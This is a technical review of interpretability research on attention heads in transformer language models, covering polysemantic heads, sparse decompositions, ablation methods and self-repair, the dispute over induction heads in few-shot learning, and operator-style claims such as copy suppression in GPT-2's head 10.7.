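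The head's activations suggest that it treats years and split words differently, although both could be one behaviour, connecting a later piece of something to the piece before it. Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote most. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters.

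In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked a model what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They found answer-selection heads, which attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Weakening that feature on 1945 and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. The researchers warned that they had labelled each head by its role on the prompt under study and didn't expect that to be its only role.

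When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or followed a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied whatever the attended position contained. The QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content.

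The label "answer-selection head" was therefore too narrow, but the wider range of uses doesn't make the head polysemantic. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one general behaviour: it helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, partly because "relevant content" is too vague to test against every example. A description this loose could fit almost any example, as could "links the second half of a pair to the first".

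### What each test can miss

PCA gave one continuous cloud for the answer-selection head. This fits a single behaviour, but PCA shows only the directions with the most variation, and two behaviours might differ in directions it leaves out. Clusters can also mislead. A copying head that attended to months in some texts and surnames in others would write two very different kinds of vector, so its outputs would form two clusters even though it was copying in both cases. Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses.

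Feature attributions, the method behind the rhyme-matching result, look more closely at why a head attended to a particular token. If the residual stream at the current position is roughly a sum of features $f_a$, and at the attended position a sum of features $g_b$, then the score before scaling is roughly

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_b$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the attention. In one example involving a year, the line-width head paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. Seeing these pairs helps when the tokens themselves don't explain the attention. One Haiku head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly unrelated "a". The attribution showed that the position of "a" held a feature related to Zambia, which an earlier head had written there.

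Different pairs of features can serve the same behaviour. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended at a later "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after Mary", and, separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Both matches helped the model find "Sue".

The sum also explains only one score at a time, while attention depends on how the scores compare. With two positions to choose from, a scaled score of 5 gets over 99% of the attention if the other score is 0, but about 5% if the other is 8. Attributions also cover only the examples someone chose to look at. A later sweep over years found a limit to the line-width head's behaviour that neither its attention patterns nor its attributions had revealed.

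For the answer-selection head, the attributions left an awkward question. The features in the multiple-choice case and the sentiment case had no overlap, so the head could have been running many separate behaviours built on the same plan. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at *virtual weights*, which show how features relate once they have passed through the head's own matrices. Here is a small invented example. Take three features at right angles to one another and a key matrix that reduces them to two dimensions:

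$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the feature for "correct answer" be (1, 0, 0), "relevant sentiment" (0, 1, 0) and "line break" (0, 0, 1). The matrix maps both the answer and the sentiment to the key (1, 0), and the line break to (0, 1). Any query will therefore match the answer and the sentiment equally well, so this head's attention can't distinguish them, although the rest of the model can distinguish all three features.

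The real head does something like this. Features close to "correct answer" after the key projection were mostly other features that mark relevant content, although they were nearly orthogonal to it in the residual stream. The same was true on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

This is probably the best evidence that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but it comes from a handful of features. Features that produce the same keys could also lead to different outputs, because the OV circuit uses separate weights. In practice, the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature. One could artificially add the sentiment feature to a multiple-choice prompt and see whether the head attends to it.

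Another way to look for multiple uses is to force a head to attend to chosen tokens. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied how language models translate words whose form depends on earlier sentences, such as a pronoun whose gender depends on the noun it refers to. They set a head's attention between chosen tokens to 0.99 and checked whether the model preferred the right translation more often. They call some heads "general-purpose" because these improved accuracy across several token pairs, language directions and kinds of ambiguity.

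The experiment shows what a head's output could be useful for if the head attended to those tokens, which the unmodified head may never do. Maka and colleagues suspect that the outputs of such a head share some component across tasks. If so, "general-purpose" might describe one behaviour with many uses, as with the answer-selection head.

Luger and colleagues propose testing a head like the line-width head more directly, by finding weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output. They had not run this test when they published in May 2026.

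### Why a head can keep its behaviours apart

Researchers first worried about polysemanticity in neurons, where it has a different consequence than in heads. When a neuron in an MLP layer is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If the neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, later components can't distinguish the two from this vector without information from other neurons. The model must therefore represent the two meanings through overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called *superposition*.

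A head doesn't have this limitation. If it has 64 dimensions, it can write in up to 64 independent directions. It could write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and a later component could read either from this head alone. The QK circuit has room for the same arrangement. Suppose

$$W_{QK} = q_1 k_1^{\top} + q_2 k_2^{\top}$$

where $q_1$ responds to the last three digits of a year, $k_1$ to the "1" before them, and $q_2$ and $k_2$ to line breaks. The score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

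$$(x_i \cdot q_1)(k_1 \cdot x_j) + (x_i \cdot q_2)(k_2 \cdot x_j)$$

At "776", only the part with $q_1$ is active, so the head looks for a "1". At a line break, only the part with $q_2$ is active. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They don't know whether this is true of the line-width head, because it might share some of its behaviours with other heads.

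The behaviours still compete for attention. A head could give A a higher score than B, so that it attends to A if A is present and to B otherwise. An induction head that falls back on the start token works a bit like this. Few people would count attending to the start token as a second behaviour, but if B were informative, it would be harder to decide whether to count it.

### When one behaviour needs several heads

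In *attention superposition*, the reverse case, several heads share one behaviour and none shows it clearly. If this is common, a catalogue of heads will miss some behaviours altogether, however carefully someone labels each head.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for functions spread across several heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a *multi-token transcoder*, which imitates an attention layer with many small features. Each feature picks up one kind of information and moves it using its own weighted mixture of the real heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

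Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, and asked readers to treat the whole update like early results at a lab meeting. Some of the advantage could arise because a mixture of patterns is more flexible than any one of them. For example, many features combined attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one, which no single head can produce because softmax weights are never negative.

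He, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. About 25% of the small units they extracted drew on more than one original head. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction and comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. But both are induction heads, so anyone who examined either would find the behaviour. This looks more like duplication than like a behaviour hidden by being spread across heads.

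Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the behaviour must be hard to see in each head and clear only when you look at several together. They suspect that such cases exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Polysemantic heads, by contrast, are easy to find, and they came across the line-width head's other behaviours without much searching.

### Smaller units than heads

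If one head can have several behaviours, and several heads might share one, perhaps researchers should stop labelling heads. The most developed alternatives break up a whole attention layer:

| Method | What it learns | How it treats attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | Features of the heads' combined output | Doesn't explain them |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features that move one kind of information | Mixes those of the original heads |
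| Low-rank sparse attention | Thousands of small heads, few active at once | Learns new ones, shared by groups of small heads |

Autoencoder features have answered some questions that labels left open. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which look redundant. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features of head 5.1 tended to involve matches of two or more tokens, so they tested both heads on random tokens. As the match grew longer, the induction score of 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7, while 5.5 started at about 0.7. They also reduced longer matches in real text to a single token. The average score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 was still 0.43.

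Kissane and colleagues also learned more about the position signal in the Mary-and-John circuit. Three features in layer 5 depended on whether the repeated name had come before or after "and", which no one would have guessed from the induction label alone. To test this, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

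These features only approximate a layer's output. Replacing the output of one GPT-2 small layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of what the layer contributes to prediction, depending on the layer. The researchers could make sense of about 80% of a small sample of features.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, also models where information comes from. He et al. replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at a time. Each small head writes in only one direction. Some perform induction for a single token, such as "ve", and others perform it for last names or Italian text.

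In Llama-3.1-8B, the small heads also break arithmetic into steps that a label like "arithmetic head" would hide. For "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to.

Lorsa's small heads have problems too. Most are inactive, and in Pythia-160M groups of 64 share the same query and key weights, so it isn't clear that each head can be understood by itself. He et al. also looked for small heads that feed into one another's queries or keys, as a previous-token head feeds an induction head, but found none. A catalogue of these small heads might therefore describe many behaviours accurately but omit the well-known induction circuit.

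A more basic objection is that each unit in these methods can write in only one direction. A head that copies the seven days of the week needs up to seven independent directions, so the methods must split it into as many pieces, perhaps "say Monday", "say Tuesday" and so on. Each label would be correct, but none would show that the head follows one rule for all seven days. Luger and colleagues raise this objection to all three methods, and think that copying and succession may be easier to understand as single behaviours. The autoencoders do split induction in this way. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one specific token by induction, such as "board" after a repeated "black".

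One response is to regroup the pieces. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by the mixture of heads they used. Induction features clustered strongly and relied mainly on known induction heads, which suggests that the original head was a fairly good unit of analysis for this behaviour. Other clusters also made sense, including one that seemed to track a token's position in its sentence.

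The researchers had expected many small clusters for narrow associations between tokens and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between narrow behaviours and broad ones. Common behaviours may have more features, so cluster size is an imperfect guide to how broad a behaviour is. But if there really is no gap, the number of behaviours in a head will depend partly on how finely someone divides them.

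## What removing a head shows about its role

When researchers remove a head, they remove everything it does. Removing head 10.2 of GPT-2 small harms both digit copying and base64, but someone who tested only digit copying would not detect the effect on base64.

Removing a head can leave its role unclear even if the head has only one behaviour. Suppose that removing any one of four heads lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 at the end of the Mary-and-John sentence. One head copies "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. Another raises the logits of all names. A third writes a position that a later head uses to find "Mary". The fourth adds almost the same vector to every text, and later layers work badly without it. The ablation result is the same in all four cases, and shows only that the prediction depends on something the head writes. Finding out what that is takes another experiment.

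In their review of the method, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call ablation the strongest available way to validate mechanistic explanations. They also accept that ablating a head with several functions shows that the head is important but not which function it serves. The four heads show that the same limit applies to heads with one function.

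### What goes in the head's place

What replaces a head's output affects the result of an ablation. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when "Mary" comes first in a sentence and 4 when "John" does, and both orders are equally common. A later component responds to the difference from 5. In a sentence where "Mary" comes first, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value written | What the later component receives |
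|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | +1 or −1 |

If a head's output averages 5 and varies around that average to carry a signal about the names in a prompt, zero ablation removes both the average and the signal. The later component then gets a value that never occurred in training and may respond unpredictably. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes only the signal.

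Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another input. The replacement is always a value the head could have produced, but a single replacement may leave the signal intact or reverse it, so researchers need to try many. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and found that the effects varied substantially between them.

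A replacement can also change the prediction through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in the right token's logit as

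$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the part of the logit that direct logit attribution assigns to it. Suppose the original logit is 15 and removing the head takes away a direct effect of 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the expected 0.5 drop. If $S/S'$ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23, even though the head's direct effect was positive.

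Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating head 11.2 of Pythia-160M changed the divisor in the final LayerNorm, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

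### An audit of head ablation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a simple copying task to test how far ablation can support a claim about a head. GPT-2 small reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang used 100 of these sequences to choose heads and another 100 to test them.

The first problem was a programming error in an existing implementation. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by the layer's output weights. Each number in the result can contain contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, the code must therefore set its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication, but the existing implementation did so afterwards.

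Suppose a layer has two heads that write one number each, 2 and 3, and its output weights turn these into their sum and difference, (5, −1). The correct way to remove the first head is to set its 2 to zero before applying the output weights, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first output number to zero instead gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong method and the correct one had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common, which is also the usual result for two random lists. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the correlation was 0.001. The error is easy to miss because the wrong method still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking of heads.

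Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small solved none of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and the log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce 44% to 29%. Accuracy doesn't change if the right word is still the most likely one after that drop.

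Huang used log-probability to choose five heads and compared them with two controls. In 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average effect was 0.03. In 1,000 draws from the same layers as the chosen heads, it was 0.05. No draw from either control matched the chosen heads' effect of 0.41 (p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws).

This is good evidence that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they matter *especially* for copying. Removing them harmed addition about two thirds as much as copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, against an average of 0.011 for random heads, with a p-value of 0.078. Huang then committed to reporting the result of a repeat experiment before running it with 500 examples per task. The difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test (p = 0.001).

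The addition task isn't an ideal comparison, because the average log-probability of the right answer was already −7.44, or about 0.06%. A 0.3 drop in log-probability from that level may not mean the same as one from 44%. Even so, the result doesn't support calling these five heads "copying heads" in GPT-2 small.

The list of heads is another reason for caution. The five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, four of which are in the first two layers. None is among the model's strongest induction heads, such as 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, even though the task is a textbook case of induction. Perhaps removing one induction head at a time has little effect because the others perform the same function, while setting an early head to zero disrupts every later layer. Huang ran only zero ablations, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

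Huang ranks causal evidence on a ladder with five rungs. The examples here are for a supposed copying head:

| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head attends to the earlier word when the model repeats it |
| Decodability | A classifier can identify the word from the head's output |
| Intervention effect | Removing the head harms copying more than removing matched heads does |
| Specific causal contribution | Removing it harms copying more than other tasks |
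| Mechanistic role | Further experiments show how the head contributes to copying |

Huang puts the GPT-2 heads on the third rung. The ladder works less well for negative results, because a head could carry out a mechanism that researchers understand in detail and still not reach the third rung if other components compensate for its removal.

### When the model compensates

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5. With invented numbers, the contributions might look like this:

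| Component | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| A later MLP | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Change in normalisation | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **9.5** |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here the logit falls by 0.5 and the direct effect falls by 2.0, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. The later head supplies 0.8 of this, the MLP 0.4 and normalisation 0.3. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and no self-repair would also lower the logit by 0.5, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the ablation result alone.

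The later head compensates by taking over some of the missing work. The MLP compensates because it had been cancelling part of the first head's output and now has less to cancel. McGrath and colleagues describe an extreme form of each, and in both the ablation effect is zero. In one, a later component always cancels everything the head writes, so the head never affected the answer. In the other, a later component steps in only when the head is missing, so the head was responsible for the whole effect in the intact model.

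McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. In the examples they show, one later attention layer increased its contribution while most others hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the changes in later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

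Wang and colleagues wondered whether GPT-2's backup name movers arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might occasionally break components and favor models that still work when this happens, but they call this conjecture.

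Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The amount varied so much between tokens that saying "the model repairs 70% of this head" would be misleading. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the right token better without the head. Normalisation made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide. Much of the remaining repair often came from a few neurons that had been cancelling the head's output, and these neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

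Some of this apparent repair is not evidence that the model has a backup for the removed head. The change in normalisation is a side effect of shortening a vector. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other apparent repairs may also be side effects of putting the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation will probably still reveal a very important head. It is more likely to miss a moderately important one, whose measured effect may fall below the threshold. Rushing and Nanda report, only anecdotally, that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. If that is right, ablation should be more reliable for those heads than for name movers.

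### Helping, hindering or irrelevant

A head's importance can depend on which other heads are working, so Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and look for gates that make the right answers as likely as possible. The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

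The first term measures how badly the model predicts answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second gives every gate a small push, upwards if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if it is negative ($\sigma^{-1}$ is an increasing function, which they cap). Without this push, the gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once in each direction, giving $G^+$ and $G^-$, and use the pair to label each head:

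| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | Facilitating | $G^- = 0.90$ |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | Interfering | $1 - G^+ = 0.90$ |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | Irrelevant | $G^+(1 - G^-) \approx 0.90$ |

Head A stays on even when pushed off, head B stays off even when pushed on, and head C turns on or off as pushed. The method doesn't need matched prompts or a hypothesis about what a head does. This lets it work for tasks like multi-step maths, where path patching would be difficult, but it also means the labels don't describe what a head does.

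The labels also change between runs. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task with different random seeds, and counted a head as facilitating if its score was at least 0.5. These are the shares of heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Facilitating in at least one run | Facilitating in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68.5% | 1.4% |
| Common sense | 60.3% | 18.7% |
| Maths | 75.0% | 25.3% |

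For syntax, most heads can be part of a set that performs the task well, but hardly any head belongs to every such set. Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain many overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on the others. A head may therefore be labeled "irrelevant" in a single run only because other heads performed the task in that run. A gate near zero is much like zero ablation, so some heads could also be labeled "interfering" because of the artificial state the gates create.

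### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

The most important dispute based on head ablations is about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues described repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning. But their measure of in-context learning, which compares the model's loss on late and early tokens, tests a different ability.

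*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, measured few-shot accuracy directly. In one task, the model had to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar". Crosbie and Shutova replaced the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by their average output on ordinary English, and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (guessing would give 50%):

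| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove 1% of heads, random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Remove 1%, induction | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Remove 3%, random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Remove 3%, induction | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block the induction pattern in 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The effect is striking because 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B is only about ten. The last row shows a more specific test, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, such as the labels after earlier colons. In Llama, this caused most of the loss in performance that removing the heads did, which suggests that the heads contribute through that attention pattern.

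In InternLM2, however, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possibility is that a blocked head writes misleading information, because its attention weights must still sum to one and so it has to attend somewhere else. That could do more harm than replacing its output with an average. The test also doesn't show that the heads copy labels, since blocking would also remove the information from a head that used the earlier labels to work out the task.

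*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, describes how to find function-vector heads. For a task such as capitalising a word, the method averages a head's output over prompts with correct examples and inserts that average into prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The head's function-vector score is how much the insertion raises the probability of the right answer.

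Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore remove many function-vector heads as well.

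To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it considerably. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Both groups of researchers could therefore be right about the ability they measured.

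Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads. They chose these heads because their output changes answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. It isn't surprising, then, that removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more. They used separate tasks to choose and test the heads, so they weren't simply measuring the same thing twice, but the criterion for function-vector heads is still much closer to what the test measures.

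The results also don't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure accounts for most of the disagreement with earlier work, but Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, and in larger models. Overlap between the two kinds of head is a possible explanation, but it would require a few heads that score very high on both, since a head at the 90th percentile for induction wouldn't be in the top 1%. The tasks could also matter, because spotting a pattern in a string of letters may depend more on matching earlier tokens than capitalising a word does. The obvious next step is to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's experiment on the letter tasks while leaving the function-vector heads intact.

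### Having induction heads and relying on them

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, by Sabry and Belz, varies the training data to test whether high induction scores are enough to improve few-shot learning. It compares models trained only on natural text with models that also saw snippets of 20 random tokens repeated once. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and all models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation. If high induction scores were enough, the extra training on copying should have improved few-shot learning.

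In the two smaller models, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers, but few-shot performance stayed about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of tasks like those Yin and Steinhardt used. That model also had higher early peaks in induction than the models trained with snippets, which weakens the evidence against induction scores.

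Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in few-shot performance on these tasks:

| Model size | Natural text: induction, random | With copying snippets: induction, random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6%, +17.0% | −4.9%, +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6%, −4.2% | −10.3%, +3.8% |
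| 1B | −19.5%, −4.0% | −14.5%, −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did the most damage in the models trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models rely on a few essential heads, while training with snippets creates more redundant ones, and that a mechanism can be present without being "load-bearing".

The distinction is useful, but the numbers only partly support the comparison between training methods. After subtracting the effect of random removal, the natural-text model with 0.5 billion parameters loses 10.4 points and the one trained with snippets loses 14.1, which reverses their order. A gain of 17% from removing random heads also suggests that the measurements are noisy. Because 2% of a 24-head layer is less than one head, the method picks at least one head from every layer. In the largest natural-text model, only 12 of the heads it picked had a positive induction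 score, so the removal probably included many that weren't induction heads.

### Controls for a role claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a head helps with few-shot prompts by copying the label of the most similar example. They first need to check that their code changes only that head. Huang's program checks this on a small model before each experiment. The researcher should then choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another, measuring log-probabilities or logits. They should also compare it with random heads from the same layers, which the MAPS removal tests did not do. Repeating the experiment with a second kind of replacement would show whether the effect depends on what they put in the head's place.

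To show that removing a head affects a task specifically, researchers need a comparison task that the model does about equally well. They also need to rule out related functions. If the head scores high for both induction and function vectors, removing it can't show which one matters. To account for self-repair, in which other heads take over for the removed one, they can compare the head's direct effect with the effect of removing it, and remove it together with the heads most likely to replace it.

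A head that made every label more likely could still pass many of these tests. Testing the more specific claim that the head copies labels from similar examples requires patching. A researcher can change the label of the most similar example from "Foo" to "Bar" and copy only this head's output from the changed prompt into the original run. If the claim is right, the model should shift towards "Bar". Repeating the patch with a dissimilar example's label changed instead should make little difference.

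## When a role can be treated as an operator

The label-patching experiment could show that a head carries labels from similar examples to the answer. It would not show what the head does when no example is similar, or when two equally similar examples have different labels. An operator claim gives a rule for the head and the range of inputs on which the rule holds, so it has to settle such cases before anyone tests them.

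### Four things to write down

Someone who makes an operator claim has to specify the inputs it covers, a rule for the head's attention, a rule for its output, and how much of the head's effect the two rules should reproduce. For a previous-token head, the claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | English prose from web pages, at every position after the first |
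| Attention | All the weight on position $i-1$ |
| Output | $W_{OV}\,x_{i-1}$ and nothing else |
| Share of the effect | At least 90% of the rise in loss that mean ablation causes, on new text |

The output rule in this example is fairly weak because it keeps the head's own matrix. It specifies a fixed transformation of the previous token's vector but not what information the result contains. A stronger rule would specify that information, such as the previous token's identity. The last line needs a metric and a baseline as well as a percentage, because the same substitute can reproduce 90% of a head's effect on one metric and 50% on another.

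The range of inputs can be too narrow as well as too wide. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from philosophy about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson makes the bird peck falsely suggests that it would ignore scarlet. The label "S-inhibition head" had the same fault, since those heads suppress any repeated name, not just the subject's.

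### Prediction on new inputs

The easiest test is to write the rule down and run the head on inputs that were not used to write it. Luger and colleagues did this with the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which also links the two tokens of a year such as "1776". Both the attention patterns and the feature attributions fitted a rule that covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put years into a fixed prompt one at a time, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

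The wider rule is right for 987 of the 1,000 years. A test of 20 random years would have about a 77% chance of missing all 13 failures. Those failures may still matter a good deal in practice, because the years 1987 to 1999 probably appear in web text far more often than 13 years from the Middle Ages. Testing every year exposed the limit, but that is possible only when the stated range is small enough to check in full.

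Another head in the same model singles out the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as "all cities in" some country, when one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% if attention were random.

The rule does much less well on ordinary text. Some of the passages that activate this head aren't about places, and others mention places from a single region, with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory Coast" to an "a" carrying a Zambia feature. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head responds to a mismatch. But when they used the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27.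 The head also attends *from* the item that doesn't belong in this passage, rather than *to* it as in the constructed sentences.

Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% is good evidence for an operator claim about sentences built on that one template, at least for the attention half. Quoting it as the general accuracy of a "foreign-city head" would be a mistake.

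### Agreement with the weights

Checking the rule against the head's query and key vectors can cover many more combinations than a sample of sentences, and can show why the rule holds. For the foreign-city head, Luger and colleagues compared the query for each country with the keys for cities inside and outside it, after subtracting the averages. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for all others. Before the head's weights act, a country and its cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the weights reverse the relation.

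On these numbers, the head is better described as suppressing attention to a country's own cities. The foreign city gets the attention that is left, and nothing in the numbers indicates that the head directly increases attention to foreign cities. Luger and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "same-set suppression".

Unlike tests on sentences, an analysis of the weights can cover a whole vocabulary, but it requires an assumption about what the residual stream contains, and on real text the stream contains a lot more. Agreement with the weights is therefore best used to supplement tests on text, as in the study of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

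### Copy suppression in head 10.7

This head was first known as a negative name mover, because it lowers the score of the right name in the Mary-and-John task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it instead on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and in *Copy Suppression* they proposed a rule with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
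2. The head attends to the earlier appearance of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On this account, the head lowers "Mary" simply because the name movers have just predicted "Mary". When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the head with their input from sentences about other people, the head attended almost equally to the two names.

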